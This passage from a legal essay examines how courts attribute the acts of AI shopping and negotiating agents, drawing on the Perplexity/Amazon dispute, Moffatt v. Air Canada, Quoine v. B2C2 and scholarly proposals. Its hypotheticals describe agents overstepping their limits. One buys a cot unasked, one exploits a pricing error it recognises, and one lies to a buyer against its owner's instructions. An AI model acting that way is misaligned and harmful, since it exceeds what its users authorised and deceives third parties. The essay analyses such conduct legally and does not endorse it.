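The classification therefore concerns legal status and does not establish that the Assistant does nothing. A system that can find a suitable kettle, notice that the delivery date is too late and look for another has a fairly high agency profile, whatever a court calls it. Perplexity has described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Amazon quoted this description against the company, while Perplexity's lawyers preferred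 to compare the Assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at the checkout. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the court only needed to decide whom the word "whoever" covers.

The comparison with employees is more useful when something goes wrong. If Tom takes the van to visit his aunt and hits a cyclist on the way, the café owner may not have to pay, because Tom had left her errand for one of his own. An English judge said in 1834 that such a servant is on "a frolic of his own". Tom is then liable himself. If the Assistant orders twelve kettles instead of one, it cannot be sued as Tom can, so the loss has to fall on the customer, Perplexity or the seller. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify such problems in advance, then draw on computer science for ways to prevent them.

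### A cot that nobody ordered

An assistant might one day start purchases itself. If a customer tells it to keep her stocked with coffee, and it orders a bag whenever the price falls, the purchase is still her act, like a standing order at a bank, even though she chose neither the day nor the brand. But if it inferred from her browsing that she was expecting a baby and ordered a cot while she was asleep, it would be strange to say that she had accessed Amazon.

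The Assistant would then have more operational autonomy. It still would not be a person under the statute, but its conduct would belong to a different person. Without a request from the customer, only the instructions from Perplexity's servers remain, so the case that Perplexity enters the account becomes much stronger. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether greater control by a developer would have this effect. Wu's test leads to the same conclusion more directly, because the customer has not sent anyone to act for them.

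Perplexity could reply that the law requires intentional access, and that the customer was asleep and nobody at the company knew about the cot. At the June hearing Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it doesn't, it may seem that nobody intentionally accessed anything. The reply fails if Perplexity designed its product to enter customers' accounts unasked. A man who sets a machine to open every door in a street intends it to open number 12, even if he has never noticed the house. The reply is stronger if Perplexity designed the Assistant to wait for a request and the Assistant bought the cot without one.

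### Contracts made without a human reader

The customer also has to know whether she must pay for the cot. American contract law had rules for this before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. Under the act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

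The official commentary on the uniform act treats an electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it. The 1999 commentary assumes that the program stays within its preset instructions. It adds that programs may come to act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts could then adapt the definition.

Gervais and Nay argue that such a contract can exist even when nobody intended that particular bargain, because the decision to use the system for making deals supplies the intention the law needs. Contract law looks at what people's words and behaviour reasonably convey rather than what they privately meant. In 1954 a Virginia court held Zehmer to a written agreement to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because he had appeared to be making a serious offer. A customer who switches on automatic purchases is likewise answerable for the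 purchases that follow. If the feature arrived in an update she never saw, it is much harder to identify a decision of hers that could bind her.

### The airline's chatbot and the trader's algorithm

Two decisions from other countries show what courts can attribute to the people behind a program. The first, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned what a program said. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the same site showed that this was wrong, and the airline refused him the reduction. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages.

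Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to reject, because if Air Canada had been right, any company could escape responsibility for what it tells customers by having software tell them.

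*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned how to judge knowledge when programs make the trades. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine cut off price data to its exchange, and its system began closing some customers' positions at whatever price was available. It accepted offers from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading company. The program's author had set it to ask 10 bitcoin for one ether, another digital currency, whenever it lacked the data to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received roughly 250 times that. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

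Under the law the court applied, a contract made by mistake can be void if the other side knew of the mistake. But programs on both sides had made these contracts. The majority reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and had no knowledge of its own. They therefore asked what its author had known or believed between writing it and the trades. He had chosen the extreme price as a precaution, without expecting that anyone would accept it only by mistake or intending to exploit such a mistake. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

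The majority's method suits a program whose author typed in the price better than it suits the Assistant. Suppose a shop lists a $400 coffee machine at $4. The Assistant writes "probably a pricing error, order before they correct it" in the record of its reasoning, and buys one. Neither the customer nor the people who trained the model knew anything about the coffee machine. If only human knowledge counts, the customer may keep the machine. If she had sent Tom and he had thought the same thing, the shop could probably have recovered it, because the law generally treats what an employee learns while doing his job as known to his employer.

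### Status, attribution and intention

Gervais and Nay's proposal would make a difference in a case like this. They separate three questions: whether a system is a person in law (legal status), whose act its conduct counts as (attribution), and what rules the people who build and use such systems should follow (governance). They give AI systems no legal status of their own, but they think courts can still treat some of what the systems do as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute it to a person or a company.

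Air Canada treated the first two questions as one when it tried to avoid attribution by claiming a separate status for its chatbot. The appeals court in the Perplexity case also moved quickly from status to attribution. Saying that the assistant is not a person settles its status, but the claim that the user accesses Amazon is about attribution and needs separate reasons.

The proposal rests on Gervais and Nay's view that the law uses intention to allocate responsibility, not to describe somebody's mind. In contracts, intention separates real commitments from jokes and casual talk. In criminal law it helps decide how much blame someone deserves, and elsewhere it can trigger stricter duties. Courts infer it from conduct in all these areas, and they convict companies of crimes that require it. A court could therefore treat the Assistant as having known about the pricing error, and let the shop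 recover its coffee machine, without deciding whether software knows anything.

This seems right for undoing a bargain, because the customer gets her $4 back and loses only a windfall. It would be unfair if a prosecutor used the same step to convict her of fraud. Gervais and Nay can accept the first use and reject the second because they tie intention to particular purposes. For crimes, they favour a limited use of offences such as recklessness and endangerment, which concern how somebody decided to deploy a system. But judges would need to know in advance which purposes justify the fiction. Gervais and Nay offer a list of factors instead of a fixed rule, which may make it hard for a company to plan when deciding whether to let an agent negotiate for it.

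### What fifty trials can establish

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to test whether current agents behave in ways from which a court might infer intention. In the first, they gave an agent a goal and introduced one failure after another while it worked. It did not change its goal in any of fifty trials. In the second, Gervais and Nay report that negotiating agents developed strategies nobody had programmed.

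The first result matters in law because persistence is ordinary evidence of intention. If a man tries the door of a house, then a window and then the skylight, a jury will not believe he pushed the door by accident. An agent that keeps looking for another way to reach the same goal after each failure provides similar evidence. It does more than a thermostat, which has a fixed goal but only one way of pursuing it.

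Fifty trials are not many, however. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of changing its goal in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no change at all would be

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about one in thirteen. So the result is compatible with an agent that abandons its goal now and then, which would matter to a company running thousands of them. Nor does persistence show that the goal was the agent's own, since the experimenters had supplied it. An agent may also persist when it should stop. The model that kept collecting a useless key in Arghal's mazes was persistent in a way, but it was not sensibly pursuing anything.

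A negotiating strategy that nobody programmed may still come from the training text, which contains a great deal of haggling. This origin doesn't make the strategy less effective, but it makes calling it new hard to justify. The experiments also could not show that the agents understood what a binding promise is.

Gervais and Nay do not claim that the agents are conscious or have moral standing, and their legal argument does not depend on either. Laboratory results can show that an agent's conduct is organised enough for attributing intention to it to make sense, and that the person who started the agent may not have chosen the steps it took. But if intention in law is only a device for allocating responsibility, these results cannot settle when courts should use it.

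### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024) that the law can deal with AI programs without finding intentions in them. They compare the programs to agents that lack intentions but can still harm people. When a party's intentions are missing or unknowable, the law can already presume that the party intended the foreseeable results of its conduct, or hold it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people and companies that build and use AI programs. They add that using a program instead of a person should not reduce the care someone owes.

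Their approach works well for MJ Rathbun, because a court would only have to decide whether the agent's operator had taken reasonable care, not whether the agent bore Shambaugh a grudge. It also fits *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that an airline had been careless without asking what its chatbot meant.

Gervais and Nay reject the view that responsibility must always be traced to a human actor because machines have no minds, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. But they also report that Ayres and Balkin accept ascribing intentions as one of the law's methods. The remaining disagreement is about whether a court should ever look for signs of intention in the machine's own conduct, or only at what people did in building and using it.

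This is most likely to matter in negotiation. Suppose a woman selling her car has an agent bargain for her. It falsely tells a buyer that somebody else has offered $9,000, and he pays $9,500 for a car worth $8,000. She had tested the agent and told it not to lie, and she knew nothing about the claim. The buyer can probably cancel the sale anyway, since an important false statement can be grounds for cancelling even if it was innocent. To recover damages for fraud, he normally has to show that somebody lied knowingly. Gervais and Nay's approach would allow a court to treat the agent's statement as a deliberate lie and attribute it to the seller. Under a standard of reasonable care, she would owe no damages, because she had been careful.

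But if she had employed a human salesman who told the same lie to make the sale, she would usually have been liable for his fraud, however carefully she had chosen him. A standard of reasonable care would therefore leave her better off for having used software, which Ayres and Balkin say should not happen. They count liability without fault among the law's options, and applying it to such cases would avoid this result. The seller would then pay whether or not anyone could say what her software agent had intended.
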